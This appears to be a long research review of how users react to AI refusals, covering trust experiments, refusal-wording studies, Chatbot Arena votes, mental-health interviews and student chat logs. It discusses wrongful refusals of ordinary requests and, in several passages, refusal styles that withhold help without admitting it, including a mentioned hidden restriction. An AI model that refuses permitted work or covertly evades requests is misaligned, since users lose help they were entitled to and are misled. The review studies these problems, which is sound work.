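Researchers at Dalhousie University tested whether people notice when an automated aid gets better. Participants looked at 300 images of blue and orange squares and judged which colour covered more of each one. The task was hard because the split was always 51 to 49 and each image appeared for 1.2 seconds. The aid recommended an answer for every image. For 53 participants, it was right on half of the first 50 images, and its accuracy then rose by ten percentage points every 50 images until it made no mistakes. Participants got no feedback on whether their own answers or the aid's were correct.

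Participants rated their trust in the aid every ten images, and their ratings kept falling even after it had become perfect. The researchers suggest that people quickly learned to disregard the aid's advice and then stopped checking how good it was. They received no feedback, so checking the advice was the only way they could have discovered that it had improved.

Another 49 people used an aid that started at 70% accuracy and reached 100% halfway through. Their trust rose as the aid improved, then levelled off. People can therefore notice improvement without feedback if the system is useful from the start. This is encouraging for AI assistants, since most people who are wrongly refused have also received many useful answers.

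The experiment is only a partial test of the hot stove effect, because participants could ignore the aid's recommendations but not avoid seeing them. Participants also seem to have kept using the recommendations. Those whose aid improved from 50% gave more correct answers as it got better, while saying they trusted it less.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured use directly in a follow-up with 80 people. Participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer, and the researchers recorded how often they switched when the aid disagreed with them. Trust stayed flat whether the aid improved or got worse. People tended to switch more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse. The difference between these two trends was statistically significant, though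 neither trend was on its own.

People may have switched to the aid's answer more often without noticing that the aid had improved. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, and so more willing to change them.

Missing feedback can't fully explain the flat or falling trust. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people the right answer after every image, and their trust still did not follow the aid's accuracy. People who started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even as it became no more accurate than a coin toss. Participants' own accuracy again rose and fell with the aid's, which suggests that they were relying on it.

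Berger and colleagues found that people relied more on a system when they could see it improve, whereas in the Dalhousie study stated trust did not increase. If the same holds for assistants, a fix could bring back use among people who still see the assistant's answers well before surveys show any recovery in trust.

### Routes back to use

People who have stopped checking a system themselves can still learn from others that it has improved. *Hot Stove Effect*, Denrell's summary of this research, notes that people try things they would otherwise avoid when their friends do them or their boss tells them to. An employer that chooses an assistant for the whole company overrides any employee's earlier decision to avoid it. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter, cites a study of London commuters by Larcom, Rauch and Willems that shows how useful being forced to try something can be. A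 strike on the Underground forced people to try new routes, and some kept using them after it ended.

Reports from other users are less dependable, because these users may have stopped looking too. *Social Learning with Limited Attention* (2024) shows the same weakness in online reviews when customers read only the newest one. Suppose good and bad reviews are equally likely, but 40% of customers buy after reading a good one and only 20% after reading a bad one. Each buyer's review replaces the last, so a good review stays at the top for 2.5 customers on average and a bad one for five. The newest review is therefore bad two-thirds of the time. The bias disappears if customers consider the full history, but for an assistant that has just improved, that history would be out of date.

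News of a fix can change a user's mind before they try the assistant again. In the worked example, the user expects a refusal rate of 18.2% if nothing has changed and 1% if the fix worked. Trying again makes sense once the user thinks there is at least a 38% chance that the fix is real. An announcement that names the kind of request the assistant now accepts might persuade them of that, but a general statement about improved safeguards probably wouldn't.

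A free trial is of limited help because it doesn't remove the main deterrent to trying again, which is the risk of another refusal in an emergency. The user can avoid that risk by resubmitting the old request when it isn't urgent. A filter that reads only the text will treat the request as it would in an emergency, but a refusal will waste only a few minutes. An answer to the question the assistant once refused is also much better evidence of a fix than seven answers about something else.

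Providers could make it easier for former users to learn that a system was fixed. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning asked participants to watch short videos of strangers and decide whether to trust each one in an economic game. Participants greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. The error was smaller among participants who learned what every stranger would have done, including those they hadn't trusted, than among those who learned this only about strangers they had trusted or who received no feedback.

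An assistant's provider could offer similar feedback by rerunning a wrongly refused request after a fix and sending the user the answer. The answer would come too late for the emergency, but the user would know what to expect next time. The provider would need the user's permission to keep the request, and a company dealing with a theft of credentials might well refuse to give it.

### Where the theory fits badly

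In the worked example, people keep an exact count and never forget, but Denrell and March found that the effect weakens when people learn slowly or remember less reliably. Someone who forgets the refusal but keeps a generally good opinion of the assistant will go back to it. However, forgetting also leads people back to systems that are still bad.

Fading memories alone don't always bring people back. If every past request comes to count half as much, the user's record shrinks from 2 refusals in 11 requests to the equivalent of 1 in 5.5, and the expected refusal rate is still 18.2%. But four helpful answers would then be enough to bring the user back, instead of seven.

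People also know that AI models change quickly, which may be the most important difference between an assistant and a restaurant with bad food. If the user in the example thinks there is a 10% chance each month that the provider will fix the fault, the chance that it has been fixed passes 38% in the fifth month, and the user would then try again without having heard about a fix. The hot stove effect should be stronger among people who think of a refusal as a permanent rule, or who don't follow AI closely enough to expect changes.

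Usage records from the model service OpenRouter show that some people do return. *State of AI* (2026) grouped users by the month in which they first used a model and tracked how many were active in later months. Most groups shrank fast, and even two of the most loyal had kept only about 40% of their users by the fifth month. But in some groups that had started with DeepSeek models, the share of active users rose again after two or three months. The report attributes this to people trying other models and finding that DeepSeek's suited them better. The records don't show why anyone left or came back, and a change in price could have had the same effect.

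Other OpenRouter data suggest that many customers don't keep comparing models. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8% of applications on the service used two or more models in the latest month covered. Developers of the other applications would not have noticed an improvement in a rival model through ordinary use, though they may have tested rivals elsewhere.

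Laboratory evidence for the effect is mixed too. Fujikawa, in *On the Relative Importance of the Hot Stove Effect*, notes that earlier studies of choices based on experience disagreed about how well the effect describes behavior. The sharp cut-off in the worked example also poorly describes Tolmeijer and colleagues' house hunters, most of whom went back to the system after bad advice. Many people probably react to a refusal by using the assistant less often for that kind of task, and each use gives them a chance to discover the fix.

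## Experiments in which people judge refusals by language models

Whether people use an assistant less after a refusal depends first on how badly they take it. A small set of studies showed people refusals by language models, rather than mistakes, and asked for their reactions. These studies provide evidence on whether a refusal lowers trust. Some also asked people whether they would use the system again, but none measured actual reliance.

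### Refusals compared with right and wrong answers

People who complain about a refusal may be comparing it with the perfect answer they hoped for, when the AI would otherwise have given a wrong one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared right answers, wrong answers and refusals. They recruited 599 adults in the United States, nearly three-quarters of whom used AI tools at least a few times a week. Each participant read 18 everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum or whether lawyers may lie for their clients. After each question, a reply appeared on screen as if an AI were typing it.

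The researchers had in fact prepared the replies in advance with two commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they told to make some replies false but believable. One group of participants saw nine right answers and nine wrong ones. In the other four groups, two or four of the replies were refusals, and half of the rest were right and half were wrong. The refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question." In two of these groups, the refusal also gave a reason, either that the system had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

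Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. At the end, they rated the system as a whole on 13 items, which the researchers averaged into one score. Twelve of the items were adjectives such as "competent", "trustworthy" and "helpful", and the thirteenth was their intention to use the system in future. The table gives the averages. The scores for the whole system are estimates for a person with an average need for definite answers, which the researchers also measured.

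| Group | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals | All 18 replies | System as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 | 3.35 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 | 3.32 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 | 3.21 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 | 3.22 |

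In every group, people were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, by at least one point. They could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and that of wrong answers at about 3.1. Since 3.1 is just above the middle of the scale, people on average found the wrong answers doubtful rather than plainly false. The result therefore shows that people prefer a doubtful answer to none, but this may not hold for answers they know to be false.

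People also seem to hold this preference without quite endorsing it. When asked at the end whether they would rather get some answer from an AI than no answer, participants averaged 3.03 out of 5, which is almost exactly neutral.

Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a system should have refused. One of the questions was how to prevent someone from choking during a seizure, and a believable false answer to it could get a person hurt. Nahar and colleagues warn that training models on ratings like these may teach them to guess.

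Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for a system that keeps failing to answer. The reasons may also have seemed formulaic to people in the four-refusal group, who saw each of the two stock reasons twice. Even the best-received refusals scored more than a point below wrong answers.

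The refusals made little difference to how accurate or satisfying participants found the system's other replies, whether those replies were right or wrong. So participants didn't take refusals as a sign that the system answered only when it was sure, and they didn't become suspicious of the answers it gave. This supports the idea that a refusal does less damage than an error because it gives people no reason to doubt the system's other answers, at least when the system declines for lack of knowledge.

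### Why the overall rating barely moved

Ratings of the system as a whole did not differ significantly between the five groups (F = 0.55, p = .698). On a five-point scale, the group without refusals rated it 0.09 points higher than the average of the other four (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). Refusals may therefore have lowered ratings by as much as a quarter of a point, but a much larger drop is unlikely.

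Of the 13 items, the intention to use the system again is the most relevant to long-run reliance, but the combined score could hide a change in it. If refusals had lowered that item by one point and left the other twelve unchanged, the combined score would have fallen by only 0.08. Such an isolated drop is unlikely, because people who rated the system well on the other items also tended to say they would use it. Still, a flat combined score is weaker evidence about intentions than about general opinion.

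Although the average was flat, the effect of refusals also varied with people's need for cognitive closure, which is a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. The researchers measured this trait with six statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Among people one standard deviation above the trait's average, the system that never refused scored 3.64 and the refusing systems about 3.23. If the trait follows a bell curve, roughly one person in six is at least that far above the average. Among people one standard deviation below the average, the refusing systems scored slightly higher (3.30 versus 3.06), though that difference could be due to chance.

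People with a strong need for closure scored the refusing systems nearly the same as the other group did, but they scored the system that always answered much higher. They were also worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If a provider loosened its refusals to please these users, it would give them more guesses, which they are less able to spot than other users are.

Several features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to an urgent request. The refusals came from a lack of knowledge, so they didn't imply that the user had bad intentions. Participants didn't need the answers, since the researchers had chosen the questions and pay didn't depend on the replies. The session took about 17 minutes. Because the replies came in random order, the researchers couldn't test how a refusal affected people's judgement of later replies. Even the groups with rare refusals saw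 two of them, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of one.

The comparison system, which never refused, was also inaccurate, with half of its answers false. Replacing two answers with refusals removed one right answer and one wrong one on average, so the refusing system misled people a little less often. An assistant that is nearly always right has few wrong answers for refusals to replace, and its refusals might stand out more.

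Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study that gives the finding some support. It looked at classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. People considered classifiers that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as those that made a prediction every time.

### How the wording changes the reaction

When a system refuses because of a policy rather than a technical inability, the user may think it could have helped. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) studied reactions to both kinds of refusal in *As an AI language model, I cannot*. According to Li and colleagues' summary, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than denials that gave some information or pointed them to something else.

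*Let Them Down Easy!*, by Zheng and colleagues, uses three of Wester's refusal styles and adds a fourth. In a direct refusal, the model only declines ("I can't answer that"). In an explained refusal, it also gives a reason. In a redirection, it declines but offers related information. In partial compliance, the new style, it gives only general information, without saying that it has left anything out.

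The 480 participants each used four chatbots and sent each chatbot two requests, one with a harmless purpose and one with a malicious purpose. The requests were neutrally worded, and participants read the purpose on the screen and imagined it as their own. For instance, a question about common methods for preventing network intrusions came either from an IT specialist protecting an employer or from a hacker who wanted to get past the defences. Hugging Face ran into a similar problem, where the same text could have come from either side.

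In one group, the chatbots answered the harmless requests in full and refused the malicious ones. In the other group they did the opposite, so each participant in that group received four wrongful refusals, one in each style. The two groups gave 3,840 ratings of single responses. One of the things participants rated, from 1 to 7, was how likely they were to continue using the chatbot. A full answer scored about 5.5. The table shows how far each style scored below a full answer to the same kind of request.

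| Style of refusal | Harmless purpose | Malicious purpose | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.47 | −2.49 | −2.98 |
| Explained refusal | −2.65 | −1.73 | −2.19 |
| Redirection | −2.56 | −1.96 | −2.25 |
| Partial compliance | −1.43 | −1.01 | −1.21 |

The last column contains the published estimates, and the other two are sums of coefficients from a more detailed regression in the same paper. Zheng and colleagues conclude from that regression that people reacted worse to refusals when playing a malicious user than when playing a harmless one. But in their design, the purpose of the request and the participant's group fully determine whether a chatbot refuses, so the regression can't be used to separate the effects of these three factors, and its individual coefficients mean little. Their sums are still meaningful because they give the average rating for each combination.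 These averages show the opposite of what the paper concludes, since wrongful refusals lowered ratings more than justified ones, whatever the style of refusal. Part of this difference may have come from participants seeing the same chatbots help with malicious requests.

A blunt wrongful refusal moved people from fairly likely to keep using the chatbot to fairly unlikely. Partial compliance reduced that likelihood by less than half as much. It also did best on helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration. An explanation helped most with transparency, where explained refusals scored 1.1 points below a full answer and direct refusals 2.6 points below.

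These ratings probably make partial compliance look better than it would in use. Participants judged each response as soon as they had read it, without having to use it. Zheng and colleagues told the model that wrote the partially compliant responses to make them "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and their sample response about a chemical process mentions only "several chemical reactions under varying temperature conditions". A reader who doesn't need the information may find that acceptable, but a nurse who got a similarly vague response while a patient waited would find out within a minute that it didn't answer the question, and might spend several more minutes rephrasing the question before realizing that the assistant was never going to answer it.

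Like the hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5, this style withholds help without admitting it, so a user who discovers the evasion may react worse in the long run than one who was refused openly.

An assistant could avoid this by giving the general information and stating plainly what it has left out. Zheng and colleagues didn't test that version. The closest style they tested, redirection, scored a full point worse than partial compliance, which may mean that much of the advantage comes from not admitting to a refusal. However, redirection also moved people on to a safer topic instead of telling them something about their own, which could also explain the lower score. If partial compliance kept most of its benefit when the assistant said what it had left out, that version would be a strong candidate for a training target, which is how Zheng and colleagues want developers to treat partial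 compliance.

The role-play is a further weakness. Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether participants kept to the purpose they had been given, and being refused while pretending to be an IT specialist can't hurt much. People might feel more indignant when an assistant treats them as suspects for making an honest request of their own.

### Votes between two answers

People who write their own requests care at least somewhat about the answer. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website type a request, read responses from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch kept only exchanges with a single request, so that later messages couldn't influence the vote.

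To find the refusals among nearly 100,000 responses, Pasch labelled 3,500 by hand and trained a small language model to sort the rest. The model put 88% of a test sample in the right category. Ethical refusals were responses that declined a request as unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, while technical refusals cited a lack of ability or information. Responses that began with a disclaimer but then tried to help had their own categories.

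| Response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer, then help | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer, then help | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their votes, compared with 36% for normal answers. When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won only 4% and technical refusals won 13%. In many of the ties, both models presumably refused. The gap remained after Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for the length of their responses, so the low scores don't simply reflect weak models refusing often.

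The voting data can be used to roughly separate wrongful refusals from justified ones. Pasch ran the requests behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate speech, violence and illegal activity. The tool did not flag 70% of them. Many of these were low-stakes, such as requests for light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in a video game. Refusals of unflagged requests lost 55% of their votes and won 7%, while refusals of flagged ones lost 43% and won 11%. The tool can miss harmful requests, so not all of the 70% were wrongfully refused. But the difference is in the same direction as the averages from *Let Them Down Easy!*, with people minding a refusal more when they had a good reason to ask.

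Longer ethical refusals won more often, by about nine percentage points per standard deviation of length. Pasch interprets this as a sign that people appreciate context and alternatives. But length was associated with a similar gain of about eight points across all responses, so the effect may have little to do with refusals in particular. Length made no significant difference among technical refusals.

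A vote of this sort doesn't measure whether someone who votes against a refusal later returns to the model that wrote it. The voter can reject the refusal with no effort because a second response is on the same screen, whereas someone using a single assistant must find an alternative. The vote also records which response was better but not by how much, so a refusal that every visitor found slightly less useful would lose as often as one that made every visitor furious. And since the site doesn't name the models until after the vote, visitors are judging a piece of text rather than an assistant they know and might stop using.

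The models are old too. Pasch first posted the analysis in January 2025, so every vote was cast before then, and the assistants of late 2026 may refuse different requests and word their refusals differently. People probably still prefer an answer to a refusal, but the exact percentages have probably changed. Visitors to the site were also self-selected, and some presumably came to see what the models would refuse.

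### One bad reply and the system as a whole

When people judge refusals one at a time, they rate them near the bottom of the satisfaction scale and rarely prefer them to a normal answer. Blunt refusals lead people to say they probably won't use the chatbot again. Yet Nahar and colleagues' participants had about as high an opinion of a system that refused four of 18 questions as of one that refused none.

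Much of the gap probably comes from how many other responses people had seen. Each chatbot in *Let Them Down Easy!* gave only two responses, so when participants rated a refusal, it made up half or all of what they knew about that chatbot. They also rated it straight after the refusal, when a failure does the most damage. In the other experiment, participants gave their rating at the end, after at least 14 ordinary answers.

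Simple averaging explains part of this. An unexplained refusal scored 1.23, which is 2.15 points below the 3.38 average for replies from the system that never refused. Spread over 18 replies, one such refusal lowers the average by 0.12. But the refusals affected opinion of the system even less than averaging would suggest. In the groups that saw refusals, average satisfaction with the replies was 0.16 to 0.47 points lower, while the score for the whole system was only 0.03 to 0.14 points lower. The two scales measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but people don't seem to have held the refusals against the system in proportion to how much they disliked them.

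This might not be true of a refusal that matters. Averaging gives every reply the same weight, but someone with an emergency wouldn't. Suppose a person gets 17 ordinary replies and one refusal in an emergency, and gives the refusal 20 times the weight of any other reply. Their average then falls from 3.38 to about 2.22, a drop of 1.16 points, compared with 0.12 under equal weighting. The weight of 20 is invented, and no study has measured the real one, which could also shrink as time passes after the emergency.

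The reason for the refusal may also matter. Nahar and colleagues used only refusals for lack of knowledge, and in the Chatbot Arena votes these did twice as well as ethical ones. The two kinds of refusal followed different requests, so the gap may not be due to the reason given. But it fits the distinction between competence and integrity in research on trust repair. People can allow for a gap in a system's knowledge by asking it about other things, whereas a refusal on moral grounds might affect their view of the whole assistant. Repeating Nahar and colleagues' experiment with wrongful ethical refusals could test this cheaply.

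The evidence so far suggests that a provider could badly misjudge the damage from refusals by relying only on ratings of single replies or only on a general satisfaction survey. The ratings would make every refusal look like a lost customer, while the survey might show nothing even if a minority with urgent requests had already left. A regular user who gets an occasional refusal on a routine question will probably be annoyed but keep using the assistant. Users are more likely to leave if the refusal makes up most of what they know about the assistant, either because they are new to it or because it was the only time they really needed help.

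## Refusals to people seeking mental health support

Participants in the refusal experiments had little to lose. People who turn to an assistant because they are grieving, depressed or thinking of suicide may have much more at stake. Stanford researchers found that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults had used language models for mental health purposes.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked people seeking mental health support about refusals they remembered. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. They recruited the users through Reddit forums on mental health and AI, university message channels and personal contacts, and the professionals through clinics and professional organizations. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals for 40 to 60 minutes each.

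Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support. Tang and colleagues define refusals broadly, so an answer that changes the subject counts even if the assistant never says it is declining. Some of the refusals were arguably the right response.

Everyone in the survey rated scenarios based on 18 incidents from news stories and Reddit posts. The scale ran from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These ratings are surprisingly mild, since most of the incidents came from people complaining about a refusal. Participants rated same-day effects as worse (3.49) than effects over days, weeks or longer (4.07), so they seem to have expected the harm to fade, although they were guessing how someone else would feel.

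### From expectations to the wording of a refusal

Tang and colleagues divide the experience of a refusal into five stages: the expectations people bring, the moment that triggers the refusal, its wording, the referral to other help, and what people do afterwards. They argue that the harm depends on all five stages, so a test that checks only whether a model refused the right request will miss much of the harm.

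Expectations explain some of the strongest reactions. One man had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles and hearing acquaintances describe their conversations with it. When it refused to discuss something, he was angry, because he thought a friend should talk about everything. A younger man knew he was dealing with a machine but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help him in an online dispute.

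Users and professionals wanted assistants to explain their limits at the start. One clinician tells all her patients in advance that she must act if she thinks they may kill themselves. A similar warning from an assistant should make a later refusal less shocking, though it might also make some people share less from the beginning.

In the clearest wrongful refusals from the interviews, the assistant misread the user's intentions. A man over 65 remarked that one drink now tired him more than several had when he was young, and the assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice. A woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when it told her it couldn't break curses. The man said such a reply made him feel the assistant was no longer on his side, and he wondered what would happen to the information he had given it.

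Both of them wanted the assistant to ask what a user meant before refusing, as professionals routinely do. One reviewed a case in which a user had asked where to find methamphetamine. She understood why the assistant declined but said a clinician would have asked what the person was really seeking.

Users disagreed more about which wording was worse than about whether refusals hurt. A woman who relied on chatbots for company while managing a disability felt ashamed the first time an assistant bluntly told her it couldn't discuss something, but she came to prefer blunt refusals because she could at least tell what was happening. She called the softer kind, which steers the conversation elsewhere, "camouflage", and thought it felt gentler only to newcomers. Her view is a reason to be cautious about the experiments on wording, in which people preferred vague answers but had only just started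 using the chatbot.

She also liked a message from Replika, a companion app, saying that it was still learning to talk about the topic. This wording is misleading if the app has a rule against the topic, because it makes the refusal look like a lack of ability.

### Referrals to other help

Many of these refusals end with advice to see a professional or call a crisis line. Whether users found this advice helpful depended partly on what help they could reach. The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend later decided it had been right to tell him to seek help, and noted that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

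The woman with a disability was wary of 988, the US crisis line, because it had once checked her location and because a call can bring the police to someone's door. She felt that suggestions to take a walk outside ignored disabled people. The older man found advice to see a doctor "infantilizing" because he already knew that he could.

Most of the professionals supported referrals anyway. One acknowledged that giving people only a phone number might make them feel that the AI was hanging up on them, and suggested asking which of two services they would be more likely to use. Another said a referral might seem like giving up on someone but still thought it was the safest default.

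California has required companion chatbots to refer users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services since January 2026, according to *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). The paper also notes that efforts to encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes towards seeking it but not, on average, their behaviour. People with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. An assistant that stops talking after giving a crisis line number may therefore leave the people in most distress without support.

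### What people did afterwards

The table tallies what the six interviewed users described. Tang and colleagues did not count how many people left or came back.

| Behaviour | Accounts from users |
|---|---|
| Came to accept the refusal | Two |
| Moved to another assistant | One, from ChatGPT to Gemini |
| Gave up AI assistants altogether | None |
| Left an assistant and later returned | None |
| Rephrased the refused request | None |
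| Withheld information from an assistant | None |

The paper describes reactions as ranging from acceptance to "system abandonment", but its only example of abandonment is the woman who moved to Gemini, whose prayer ChatGPT had mistaken for a request to break a curse. She said Gemini couldn't go as deep as she wanted but could at least guide her. Like Hugging Face, she replaced one AI model with another. This is hard to call disuse, because ChatGPT had repeatedly deflected the conversations she wanted to have.

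People who accepted a refusal didn't always feel better. The man who was refused help in the online dispute decided the machine was only trying to be safe, but he "still felt like nobody could help me". The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend said he now starts to feel better once he realizes it shut him down for a reason. He and the woman with a disability both talked about chatbots as something they still used.

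The only account of people withholding information comes from human care. A peer support specialist, who helps people through difficulties similar to their own, described having to report clients' suicidal intentions. The specialist said that clients often feel betrayed and decide to say nothing more because they fear another call to the police. The specialist hoped that a human relationship could recover from this but doubted that an AI could repair the damage.

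If users of assistants react the same way, someone might chat with one every day but never mention suicide again, and the assistant would lose its chance to detect that the person was in danger. Nobody in the interviews reported doing this, but the older man's worry about what would happen to his information suggests how it could begin.

### Shame, rejection and nowhere else to turn

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, make the strongest claims about lasting harm. They coined the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological damage caused when a safety rule suddenly ends an emotional conversation. In their account, a person confides in an assistant, comes to feel safe with it and then experiences its refusal as rejection. The resulting shame may discourage the person from seeking help again, whether from AI or from people.

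Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis. They base it on research into attachment and psychotherapy, where ending treatment without warning counts as abandonment, and on a few reports from users. One user described feeling complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation.

The interviews support the first part of this account, since people reported shame, betrayal and a sense of losing a friend. A therapist also predicted that someone who felt hopeless would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me", but she based this on clinical judgement rather than a specific case. Neither paper shows that a refusal made anyone less likely to seek help months later.

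People with nowhere else to turn may even be less likely to leave, like the graduate students who kept using AI tools they distrusted. The woman with a disability said that without ChatGPT she wouldn't suddenly have a full social life and would just be "more alone and more sad". If they do leave, though, they lose more than people who have other support.

Even a rare reaction could affect many people. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so 0.15% is about a million people a week.

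To reduce the harm, Ni and Yang propose that an assistant acknowledge the person's feelings, explain its rule in plain language, offer at least two safe options and make clear that the limit is its own. It would then help the person plan the next step and invite them to come back. Ni and Yang haven't tested whether this works. Some of their sample wording, such as a promise to take a step "together", also seems risky because it encourages the kind of attachment that they think makes a refusal painful.

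### Models that help when they should not

An assistant that refuses too little can do worse harm. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of this risk on August 31, 2026. Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 artificial users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about real chats to make the artificial users more realistic.

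Newer models did much better than older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and more often helped people connect with human support. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the person's situation as a practical task. Axios reported in *Study* (2026) that most models were too willing to help with farewell notes, creative writing about suicide and similar tasks, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's own announcement is milder, listing farewell notes among the "few remaining instances" of help with preparing for death in recent models and calling the creative writing a grey area.

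A model may urge someone to seek support and supply harmful material in the same reply, according to Axios. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but often poor at directing people to help.

Refusing to write a farewell note for someone who is suicidal is right even if the refusal hurts them and they never use the assistant again. The decision is harder when the same request might come from a novelist, because the assistant can only tell who is asking from the rest of the conversation, if there is any. A provider that blocked all writing about suicide would turn away novelists and people who write about their own past to cope with it.

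An assistant can be cautious and still give Tang and colleagues' participants much of what they wanted. It can decline to write the note but ask what has happened, stay in the conversation and help the person contact someone. The users who felt abandoned were mostly upset that the assistant had withdrawn or misjudged them, and it can avoid both without doing everything they ask.

We can't tell from Transluce's results how real people would react to such a response, because simulated users exist only within the conversation and never decide whether to use the assistant again.

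### How common and lasting disuse might be

The interviews are too few to usefully estimate how many people leave. Even if the six users were a random sample of people who had met refusals, one user switching would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to 64%, and no users giving up AI would be consistent with a rate of up to 46%.

The six were also volunteers. Someone who has stopped using assistants is less likely to read a forum about ChatGPT or answer a call for its users, so the study could easily have missed the people most affected. But people who had an upsetting experience may have been especially keen to take part.

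Interviewees may also remember the refusal vividly but not how often they used the assistant in the following weeks, and a man who now thinks ChatGPT was right may be understating how long he stayed angry. Some interviewees had been refused several times, so their accounts can't isolate the effect of one refusal. The study also didn't compare interviewees with similar people who had never been refused, some of whom would have stopped using assistants anyway.

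A larger survey could include people who had quit. If 24% of 2,000 randomly chosen adults had used a language model for mental health, that would be 480 people, including former users. If the same share of them had met a refusal as in Tang and colleagues' survey, about 195 could report what they did next, which is enough to estimate the share who quit to within about seven percentage points. A smaller share of ordinary users has probably met a refusal, so the survey might need to be several times larger. It would still rely on memory, and only usage records could show how long people stayed away.

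## A year of students' ChatGPT logs

Chat histories, unlike interviews, don't depend on memory. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the full chat histories of 36 undergraduates at a public university in the north-eastern United States. The researchers paid each student $10. The histories run from December 2022 to January 2024 and contain 10,536 messages. The researchers revised their analysis in 2026.

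Two researchers read 1,882 of the messages and sorted them into 42 types, such as requests for code and expressions of frustration. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled the full set. Three types describe ChatGPT's replies: apologies, wrong or inconsistent answers, and "stated limitations", in which ChatGPT said it could not or would not do something. Stated limitations made up about 7% of all messages, or roughly 20 per student.

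Most of the refusals were probably for lack of ability or information, since ChatGPT often told these students that it couldn't browse the web, see an image or run a program. Only one of the paper's eight examples is a refusal on policy grounds, and it concerned illegal activity. The logs therefore provide some evidence on whether refusals in general reduce use, but almost none on whether wrongful safety refusals do. They also contain no measure of trust.

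### Next week's use and the time until the last message

Ammari and colleagues fitted two statistical models. The first predicts how many messages a student sends in a week from the number of each type sent the week before. Each type has a coefficient, β, which is the change in next week's messages associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in that type when the other types stay the same. The second model estimates the risk that a student still using ChatGPT stops in a given week. It gives a hazard ratio for each type of message, where 1 means no difference in risk and 0.03 means a risk 97% lower.

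| Type of message | Change in next week's messages (β) | Hazard ratio for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT apologizes | +30.75 | – |
| ChatGPT states a limitation | −12.03 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT gives a wrong or inconsistent answer | −9.37 | 0.01 |
| Student rephrases or corrects a request | −12.62 | – |
| Student expresses frustration | −11.93 | – |
| Student applies a theory to a problem | +17.52 | 0.02 |
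| Student asks for code | – | 0.02 |

A dash means that the paper does not list the type among that model's significant results.

A fall of 12 messages is sizeable, since the model's reported fit and error imply that weekly use had a standard deviation of about 35 messages. Ammari and colleagues conclude that a stated limitation can reduce use as much as a wrong answer does. They suggest that a student can challenge a wrong answer and get a correction, whereas ChatGPT presents a limitation as normal and leaves the student to work around it.

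But the coefficients describe a rise of one standard deviation, which might be three messages for one type and one message for another, so they don't show which type does more damage per message.

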